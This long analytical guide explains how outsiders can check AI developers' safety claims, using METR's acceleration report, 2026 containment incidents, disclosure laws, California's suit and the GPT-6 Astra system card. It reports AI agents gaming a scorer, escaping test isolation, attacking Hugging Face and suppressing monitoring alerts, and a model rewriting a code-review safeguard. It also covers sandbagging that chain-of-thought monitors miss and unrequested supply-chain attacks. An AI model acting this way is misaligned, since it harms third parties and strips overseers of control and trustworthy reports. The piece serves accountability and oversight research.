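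The report's main weakness is that readers can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

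His second reason is serious, but it would be more convincing if readers could see which cuts it applied to. METR found no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but it said its view had changed several times and that it lacked confidence in this conclusion. Readers have little evidence for judging the conclusion themselves, because the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

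METR's main finding deserves more trust than the same statement from Anthropic would, because METR took no payment, formed its own conclusions and told readers how much evidence was missing. The finding was also awkward for Anthropic, given Amodei's public calls to slow down. But Anthropic was about to list its shares, and rapid progress may have pleased investors, so the report may have helped the company too.

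### Whether METR's finding contradicts Anthropic

Anthropic said in the Claude Opus 5.5 card that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI. Six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The two statements are about different things, because Anthropic's covers only acceleration caused by AI.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and estimates, very uncertainly, that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the *extra* speed, the part caused by AI is:

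**1 + 0.8 × (total pace − 1)**

| METR's estimate from the index | Total pace | Pace from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| Needed to reach the threshold | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 | 2.44 |

The central estimate puts Anthropic below its threshold. Even if AI had caused all the extra speed, the total of 1.9 would still be slightly below it. But the interval extends well past 2.25, so METR's data are also compatible with Anthropic having crossed the threshold.

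Timing could also explain some of the difference. Anthropic made its statement in September, while METR's data ran into October and included models that had only just finished training. METR also found that AI's contribution was growing, so a claim that was true in September might not have been true by November.

The index could be wrong in either direction. It measures tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve faster on those than on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is. Anthropic's threshold also requires a *sustained* doubling, so someone has to decide how many months are enough.

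In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher. Based on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, she thinks the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This is her interpretation, not a finding of the report, but it shows that an informed reader can apply Anthropic's rule and reach the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's.

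Anthropic's September statement therefore still holds, but only narrowly. Mowshowitz adds that the card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. To settle the question, that report would have to state the total acceleration, the share due to AI, the months it covers and whether it includes unreleased models. METR has already seen much of the data, so Anthropic could also ask METR to say publicly whether the answer is right.

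## Checking old claims against later incidents, legal filings and court records

When something goes wrong at an AI company, outsiders often learn facts that the company had not planned to publish. They can then check the company's earlier claims against these facts. This check comes too late to prevent the harm, but it uses evidence the company did not choose.

To check an old claim, an outsider needs its date and exact wording, preferably from an archived copy, because companies edit their pages. The outsider then asks whether the claim was true, and whether the company had good reason to believe it at the time. "We test our models in isolation" could be an honest mistake in June but misleading in August, if the company discovered in July that the isolation had failed. The outsider therefore needs both the date of the incident and the date the company learned of it.

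### How long four incidents took to come out

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged cases where their models reached real computer systems they were not supposed to access. In the table, "open" marks a question a reader should still ask the company.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Those affected learned | Public learned | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face |
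| OpenAI model, Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | Open | September 10, after 84 days | Open | Open |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | Between July 21 and July 30 | Open | July 30, at least 91 days after the first case | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini | May | Open | Open | September, at least 93 days later | The press, after which Google confirmed it |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

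The Anthropic cases show why the time taken to detect an incident has to be measured separately from the time taken to disclose it. Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI's announcement, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's live systems. It published the result within nine days of that announcement. But the earliest incident dated from April, as Willison (2026) pointed out, so for about three months Anthropic either didn't look or didn't notice.

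The 84 days in the Australian case can't be split this way until OpenAI says when it found out. If it discovered the access on September 8, it told the government promptly but had a serious gap in its monitoring. If it knew in June, it didn't tell the government for most of the summer. Outsiders will find the "developer knew" column the hardest to fill, though it is the most useful one in the table.

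Even in the Hugging Face case, "knew" could refer to the attack itself or to earlier warning signs. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's own technical report lists agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and the server crash of early July. OpenAI therefore had reason to doubt its containment before the attack began, though it may not have known about the attack while it was happening.

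### What the companies had said about isolation and monitoring

Anthropic made the clearest earlier claim about isolation to its own model. In all the test runs that went wrong, it told the model in the instructions that the environment was a simulation and that the model "had no internet access". That was false. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests with it. Anthropic presumably believed what it wrote, so this looks like a mistake rather than a deception, but it also suggests that nobody had properly checked the isolation. A reader who finds "isolated environment" in a system card can reasonably ask who tested the isolation and when.

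OpenAI's position is harder to defend. A letter to the company from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states called the test environment "purportedly isolated" and complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that it was isolated. The letter is an accusation, but OpenAI agrees that its agents reached the internet. OpenAI still titled one section of its August report "Cybersecurity evaluations like ExploitGym were conducted in a secure environment" (ExploitGym is a set of hacking tasks). That title is wrong about what happened in July, and can only be right if "secure" refers to how OpenAI designed the environment.

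Claims about monitoring held up less well than claims about isolation. A new method can defeat a careful team's isolation once, but it is much harder to explain how hundreds of agents could attack another company for two and a half days without anyone at OpenAI stepping in. OpenAI's monitoring worked much faster in the September 20 incident. In early October, however, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

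An incident can also show that a claim was narrower than people assumed, even if it wasn't false. OpenAI promised safeguards during development only at the "Critical" threshold. If the models in the July tests were below that threshold, the attack didn't break the promise, but it did show that a model can do real damage at a level the promise doesn't cover. OpenAI acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards, so its claims about the protections on its public products didn't cover them either.

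### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study what its agents had done. Their August 26 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

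The investigation changed the public account of why the agents broke in. Early news reports, including one in The Decoder, said they had done so to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had been given tasks that an error in the benchmark made impossible. This matters for judging OpenAI's remedies, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that reason for breaking in.

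The researchers planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more, for a total of about 1,300. They estimate that these covered a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the main message board. Under the original plan, their report would have relied on a much smaller sample chosen by the company they were investigating.

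A single transcript could run to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. They list three problems with this:

- **Errors.** The AI agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. In an early draft of one chart, an agent had left out a large amount of data.
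- **Bias.** Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could make bad behaviour sound more innocent than it was.
- **Possible deception.** Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the misconduct. The researchers saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have caught it.

The researchers had little choice, and they spot-checked what they could. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the anecdotes about what particular agents were thinking, because the researchers could not always verify those anecdotes by hand.

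The agreed scope limits the report more than the AI agents do. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, whether OpenAI had investigated it properly, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims. Their investigation therefore should not be cited as support for OpenAI's fixes.

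OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work, and it limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The researchers state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR's only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but the tone may be gentler than the facts alone would have produced. Investigators with a legal right to access would have less reason to worry about whether companies will invite them in.

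### What disclosure laws add

Several governments now require some disclosures that companies used to make voluntarily. The table covers three sets of rules for developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Start | Main duties | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovery | The framework and model reports; from 2027, a yearly anonymised summary of incidents |
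| European Union, AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay | A summary of the training data; most safety documents go only to regulators |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | The framework, and annual reports from a new state office |

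SB 53 matters most for this check because it also penalises false statements. It bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage that risk, or whether they follow their own frameworks. The fines of up to $1 million per violation apply here too. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a case could easily depend on what the company knew and when.

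The public will learn less from the incident reports than it might expect, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Some categories require death or bodily injury. Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Another covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of the year, fits none of these categories and so did not require a report, since it began in a hacking test and injured nobody.

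The deadlines also have a weakness, because California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours also depend on what the developer has learned. If a company never searches its old test runs, the deadline for reporting an incident in them never starts. The 84 days in the Australian case might therefore break a deadline or comply with it, depending on when OpenAI learned of the incident, and only OpenAI can supply that date.

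Illinois has taken a different approach with a law on audits. An auditor can compare a company's practice with its published framework before anything goes wrong, whereas incident reports come only afterward. As with any outside evaluation, how much outsiders learn will depend on the terms, especially how much of the results the company has to publish. If the public is told only that an audit took place, it will still have to rely largely on the company's word, as readers of OpenAI's press releases do.

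### California's suit against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on November 16. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The state's central argument is that OpenAI's assurances about secure test environments and robust monitoring were misleading when compared with what happened.

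Complaints are written to persuade. The state makes its factual allegations "based on information and belief", which means that it thinks they are true but does not claim first-hand knowledge. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that no court had ruled on any of it. The main points have quite different standing:

| Statement | Standing in November 2026 |
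|---|---|
| Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI accepts responsibility for the attack; outside researchers examined the records |
| OpenAI had warning signs beforehand | Largely supported by OpenAI's own technical report |
| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times during testing | The state's account of what OpenAI told it |
| OpenAI's assurances misled the public | Allegation |
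| OpenAI put growth ahead of safety | Allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | Allegation, which OpenAI disputes |

The description of the 80 incidents changed as people repeated it. The complaint says OpenAI "lost control" of agents 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". His office's announcement, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, called the attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". A reader could conclude that OpenAI had carried out 80 cyberattacks, but losing control could also mean that an agent reached a web page it was supposed to avoid. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of the 80 were serious until the company publishes a list.

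In the introduction to its complaint, the state paraphrases OpenAI's assurances instead of quoting them. For example, it writes that OpenAI told the public its experimental tests ran "under strict control and with constant oversight". Someone checking this allegation should find OpenAI's original sentence, because a claim that it monitors its agents constantly would be clearly false, but a claim that it monitors them might not be.

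OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found. He said the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. As far as outsiders can tell, most of this is true, but it doesn't answer the claim that earlier assurances were misleading, because a company can exaggerate before an attack and still be open afterwards.

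The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". The state will presumably cite those words to argue that the safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI may answer that it learned this only from the attack.

California and OpenAI also disagree about how open the company has been since then. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a judge orders OpenAI to produce more and the state files it as evidence, outsiders may learn when the company knew about each incident.

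Penalties alone are unlikely to change OpenAI's behaviour. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, the total for 80 incidents and two named defendants would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted each misled customer separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct and a judge to order changes in how it tests models. Such an order would matter most to outsiders if it required regular public reports to the court.

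Outsiders would probably learn less from a settlement. Companies often settle without admitting anything, and the documents may stay private. In that case, the allegations would remain unproven, however large the payment.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, a step it confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

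According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which relied on an unnamed source quoted by Axios, the subpoenas cover marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards. These would let the FTC compare what a company told customers with what its staff wrote to one another in the same week. Outsiders can't make that comparison themselves, and they may never see the results unless the FTC brings a case or announces a settlement. Until then, the inquiry is very little evidence of whether either company misled anyone, and a journalist shouldn't count it against them.

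### Companies that look harder will look worse

This method favours companies that don't look for problems. Outsiders can only compare old claims with incidents they know about, and in 2026 much of what they knew came from the developers. OpenAI told California about its 80 cases, and it published both the warning signs that now support the state's argument and the finding about suppressed alerts that Bonta cites against it. He would have had far less evidence against a company that had reviewed nothing.

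Anthropic's search found three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A company with the same six bad runs that reviewed only a random 10% of its records would miss all six about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). It could then honestly announce that it had found no incidents, and on a simple count its record would look better than Anthropic's.

One remedy is to ask how an incident came to light. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a real safety process would be the first to disclose an incident like these 70% of the time, and a company without one 20% of the time. Disclosing first then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5, which raises a reader's estimate of the chance that the company has a real safety process from 50% to 78%. Having to confirm a press report has a ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.38, which lowers the estimate from 50% to 27%. This comparison favours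 Anthropic over Google, but both shifts should be smaller, because Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's announcement had made it awkward not to, and one late confirmation is weak evidence about a company the size of Google.

OpenAI falls somewhere between the two. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack, but OpenAI identified itself within a day of tracing it, when Hugging Face still didn't know who was responsible.

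Honest disclosure does not excuse the breaches of three organisations' systems. In October, according to Engadget, Anthropic's models were also caught trying to reach government sites, and one sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia. An outsider has to weigh a company's candour, which is evidence about its process, alongside what a long series of incidents shows about its control of its models.

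Companies could make their records comparable by publishing how many runs they searched, over what period, and what they counted as an incident. Readers could then compare "three incidents in 141,006 runs" with a rival's "none in 2,000" and see that the rival had checked far fewer runs. If a company says only that it knows of no incidents, the first question is how many runs it has checked. According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

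## A complete check of two releases, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. An outsider can check both releases by writing each company's main safety claim in five parts, putting the events in date order, looking for each of the four signals, and judging each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "cannot be told".

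### What OpenAI claimed about Astra

Two days before the launch, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" under its Preparedness Framework. Its other statements fill in the details:

> OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its production safeguards switched on (*version*). The main danger was severe harm from hacking, either by a malicious user or by the model acting without permission (*danger*). OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. This meant that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal (*risk threshold*). In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and overstepped its limits less often, and the company added filters and monitoring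 (*evidence*). OpenAI concluded that this was enough and launched the model, but restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities (*decision*).

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 5.5 was below the threshold for novel weapons, so its safeguards were a backup. Astra is above its threshold, so OpenAI's claim depends entirely on the safeguards.

OpenAI had good evidence for the Critical rating. Its experts supervised Astra without giving it any ideas, and the model built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. When the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular, the outside security firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 hardest real-world challenges, while Sol solved 34, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI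 deserves credit for choosing the Critical rating, because it could have used that last result to argue for a lower rating and avoid the stricter rules.

The Filipino version of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most aligned in the world. The system card doesn't support that claim, because OpenAI compares Astra's alignment only with that of its own earlier models, not with that of Google's or Anthropic's models.

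### The timeline

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI pauses some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical level of hacking ability |
| August | OpenAI pauses Astra work that does not meet its new security requirements |
| August 18 | OpenAI explains publicly why it is slowing some development |
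| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large training run it had held back |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical |
| September 3 | The rollout begins, and OpenAI publishes the system card |
| September 28 | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes further results |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached its conclusion the night before the August 7 announcement, based on tests from the previous few days. Outsiders therefore learned of the finding within about a day, nearly four weeks before the launch.

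### What OpenAI delayed

OpenAI tied its delays to specific events. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. These details, along with the pause's definite length of two weeks, support the claim that OpenAI held back training over a named danger.

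The large training run that OpenAI held until August 28 was for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not postpone the model it released on September 3. The hold shows how OpenAI was treating the next model.

OpenAI also says that it delayed parts of Astra's release, but it had not published a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI still declined to give a date on September 1. Outsiders also can't check whether OpenAI met its condition for restarting the large run, which was that new safety and security requirements were in place.

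Two circumstances weaken the training pauses as evidence that OpenAI has a real process. Its framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, so continuing without them would have openly broken a promise. The company's agents had also just attacked another business, and almost any developer would have had to change something after that. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a company with a real process would pause training 90% of the time, and a company without one 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 2.25, which raises a reader's confidence that the company has a real process from 50% to 69%.

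### What the card reveals about monitoring

OpenAI's most important admission in the card is that its monitors, which are AI models, can learn less from Astra's written reasoning (its *chain of thought*) than from Sol's. *Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can detect what another model is doing.

One reason for the decline is that Astra has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models a problem and an odd instruction about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters or to think about something else. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can write about a sunlit desk while solving an unrelated problem could, in principle, also keep a harmful plan out of its written reasoning.

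Astra also needs less written reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. When the UK institute tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write intermediate steps, Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI then tested how Astra behaved when it knew about a monitor. It instructed the model to attack a decoy server and, in some runs, mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. In those runs, Astra wrote much less even though it wasn't told to hide anything, and some of its successful attacks came with no written reasoning. Monitors that could also see its actions caught all of these attacks.

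*Sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, was much harder to catch. OpenAI told the models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's sabotaged answers but nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also covers their actions, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra.

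This matters for claims elsewhere in the card that depend on low scores, such as OpenAI's ratings of Astra as below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. The biology results are otherwise a good example of full publication, because OpenAI states what score would have worried it. On one test of predicting how viral shells assemble, Astra scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600. But a low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI found no sign that Astra sandbags without being told to, but its own results suggest that such signs would be hard to see.

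### Whether better behaviour makes up for weaker monitoring

OpenAI argues that it can release Astra despite the decline because Astra follows restrictions better than Sol. In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one flagged case, a safeguard allowed only reviewed code to go live, and Astra rewrote it to let its own code through.

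However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour partly by reading the chain of thought. If the monitor was only half as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, Astra's 34 flags would be equivalent to 68 for Sol, and most of the improvement would disappear. The true effect is probably smaller, because Astra's actions alone gave monitors more information than Sol's did. OpenAI acknowledges the limits of monitoring in general terms but does not estimate how much they affect this comparison.

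The decoy-server test avoids this problem because it counts actual attacks. OpenAI gave both models extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed an easier, off-limits target nearby. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. But the test covers only two planted services, and models can behave differently when they suspect a test.

Apollo Research found that Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting, mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 50.6% of samples. Apollo had access to a near-final version for three days, and it warned that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. That warning also applies to OpenAI's favourable results.

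### What OpenAI left out or left until later

OpenAI's stand-alone summary, *Safety overview* (2026), devotes one of its seven points to the fall in monitorability, so a reader in a hurry would not miss it. But the summary also says that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, and it leaves out the UK institute's finding that the model attacked out-of-scope targets in simulation. OpenAI published that finding the same day, deep in the full card.

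The September 1 announcement was less complete. OpenAI promised extra monitoring of Astra's reasoning but didn't mention that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* contrasted that promise with the card, which reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. The announcement and the card were published only two days apart, but many people form their opinion of a model from the first announcement.

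OpenAI also writes that it will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that models are aligned. It does not state the limit in the card, so outsiders will be unable to tell whether the next model exceeds it. If OpenAI stated the limit as a figure on one or two of the published tests, outsiders could check whether it had kept its promise.

### The safeguards on launch day

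Astra launched with several layers of protection. The model itself refused 91.5% of a set of hostile hacking prompts, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters checked conversations about hacking and biology, and could hold back a reply while another model examined it. OpenAI gave accounts it considered risky a version of Astra that refused more requests. A new monitor tracked Astra's reasoning and actions when it used tools, and could pause or end a conversation.

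OpenAI discloses gaps in that monitor. It runs alongside the model, so harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. For some requests from software developers, it can send an alert but cannot stop the conversation. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to hacking. As with the new classifier for Claude Fable 5, this disruption to customers is some evidence that the safeguards restrict the model.

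Through a programme called Daybreak Blue, OpenAI gives approved security workers a less restricted version of Astra so that they can find and repair flaws. On a set of tasks that involved writing a sample attack, Astra completed 2.4% with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The programme is meant to allow this, but for these users OpenAI's safety claim depends much more on vetting and monitoring than on refusals.

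The evidence that OpenAI's fixes worked is incomplete. OpenAI retried old jailbreaks and found that Astra resisted them about as well as before or better. Its automated searches also found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing attacks, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. OpenAI says it is still testing those changes and gives no results from retrying the new jailbreaks, so a reader can't tell whether the changes worked before launch.

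Outside tests of the safeguards were more encouraging. Four private red-team companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, though OpenAI doesn't name the companies or say how many hours they spent. Gray Swan tested prompt injection attacks on a version with safeguards turned on. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27% for Sol.

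The card's account of jailbreak testing does not mention the UK institute. The institute had broken through GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, so it would have been the best tester to try again on Astra.

### Who could object

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. Both relied on an internal report that OpenAI has published only in summary, because the full text could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold technical details, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know whether the group asked for conditions or whether leadership accepted all of them.

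The outside testers could object in print but could not stop the launch. OpenAI's card includes Apollo's warning about its own results and the UK institute's statement that it had too little time to finish some of its tests. The institute declined to make any overall claim about how well Astra can be monitored. OpenAI could easily have left out these reservations and described both sets of tests as independent, so it is a good sign that it included them. But Apollo had only three days, and the institute considers several weeks necessary for full expert red-teaming.

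### The UK institute's out-of-scope attacks

The result that most undermines OpenAI's claims concerns supply-chain attacks. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk. In some runs, without being asked to, Astra created fake identities, won the trust of simulated programmers with useful contributions, and then tried to slip malicious code into their projects.

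OpenAI included an early version of this result in the card. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Anyone using Astra for security work should therefore specify which systems it may touch.

On September 28 the institute published higher figures. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute may have changed the set-up or the way it counted attacks, so the rise from 12% to 29.2% doesn't mean that Astra got worse during September. A careful reader would compare the two methods before quoting either number.

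The 29.2% was measured with the classifiers off, so it does not estimate how often the commercial product attacks someone. The version of Astra sold to customers has filters and a monitor that might stop such an attack. SecurityBrief UK reported that the institute likewise stressed, about an earlier test of other models, that the versions it had used were not commercially available.

But the result doesn't show that the safeguards would work either. Testing that would require repeating the exercise with them on and counting the attacks that got through. The result is also more relevant to OpenAI's own use of the model than to the public product, because developers routinely turn filters off for hacking tests. The Hugging Face attack began in a test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented that attack, but that offers little reassurance about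 tests run without them. The company now monitors all of Astra's tool use internally, including during tests, which should reduce the danger.

Astra may have behaved as it did because it had identified its environment as a simulation. It often considered this possibility in its reasoning and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. The institute could not tell how much this influenced the attacks. This explanation is less reassuring because, in an earlier hacking exercise where the institute gave models live internet access, some went beyond the systems they had permission to attack. OpenAI reports 19 events in that exercise, two involving Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

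Sol's lower figure could also partly reflect lower ability, because the institute counted only completed attacks. Suppose both models tried to attack in 35% of runs. If Astra succeeded in 83% of its attempts and Sol in 18%, the results would be about 29% and 6%, even though the models were equally willing. Whether Sol was less willing or less able hardly matters to the people whose software is under attack.

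The September 28 figures appeared 25 days after the rollout began. OpenAI published the earlier 12% result with the card on September 3, so it knew about the behaviour by then, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* drew attention to it within days. Early customers could have found the warning on the day they got access, but nobody outside OpenAI could have used it to argue against the release.

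### The same check for Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* makes a general claim that the company's frontier models "undergo rigorous evaluations" to ensure that they meet its standards. Applied to Argon, that claim looks like this:

> Google tested Gemini 4 Argon (*version*) for abilities that could cause severe harm (*danger*), using the levels in its safety framework (*risk threshold*). The results were acceptable (*evidence*), and Google released the model to a restricted group (*decision*).

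Most of the details are still missing. The latest version we found of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was published on April 17, 2026. It commits Google to identifying dangerous levels of ability, detecting when a model reaches them, and preparing safeguards in advance. The next step is to find out which levels Argon reached and what Google did about them.

Google says it publishes full test results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Argon dated October 13, 2026. That could be when the card was published or when it was last updated, so the card may have appeared on launch day or up to 13 days later. A list of changes like OpenAI's would show when the card first appeared.

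Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* is an example of a fuller document. In it, Google explains how it used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement to work out how someone might misuse the model, and admits that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain. In late July 2026, Google's safety page named only Gemini 3 Pro in its section on test results, although the company had published a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. A reader should therefore check whether Argon has its own report.

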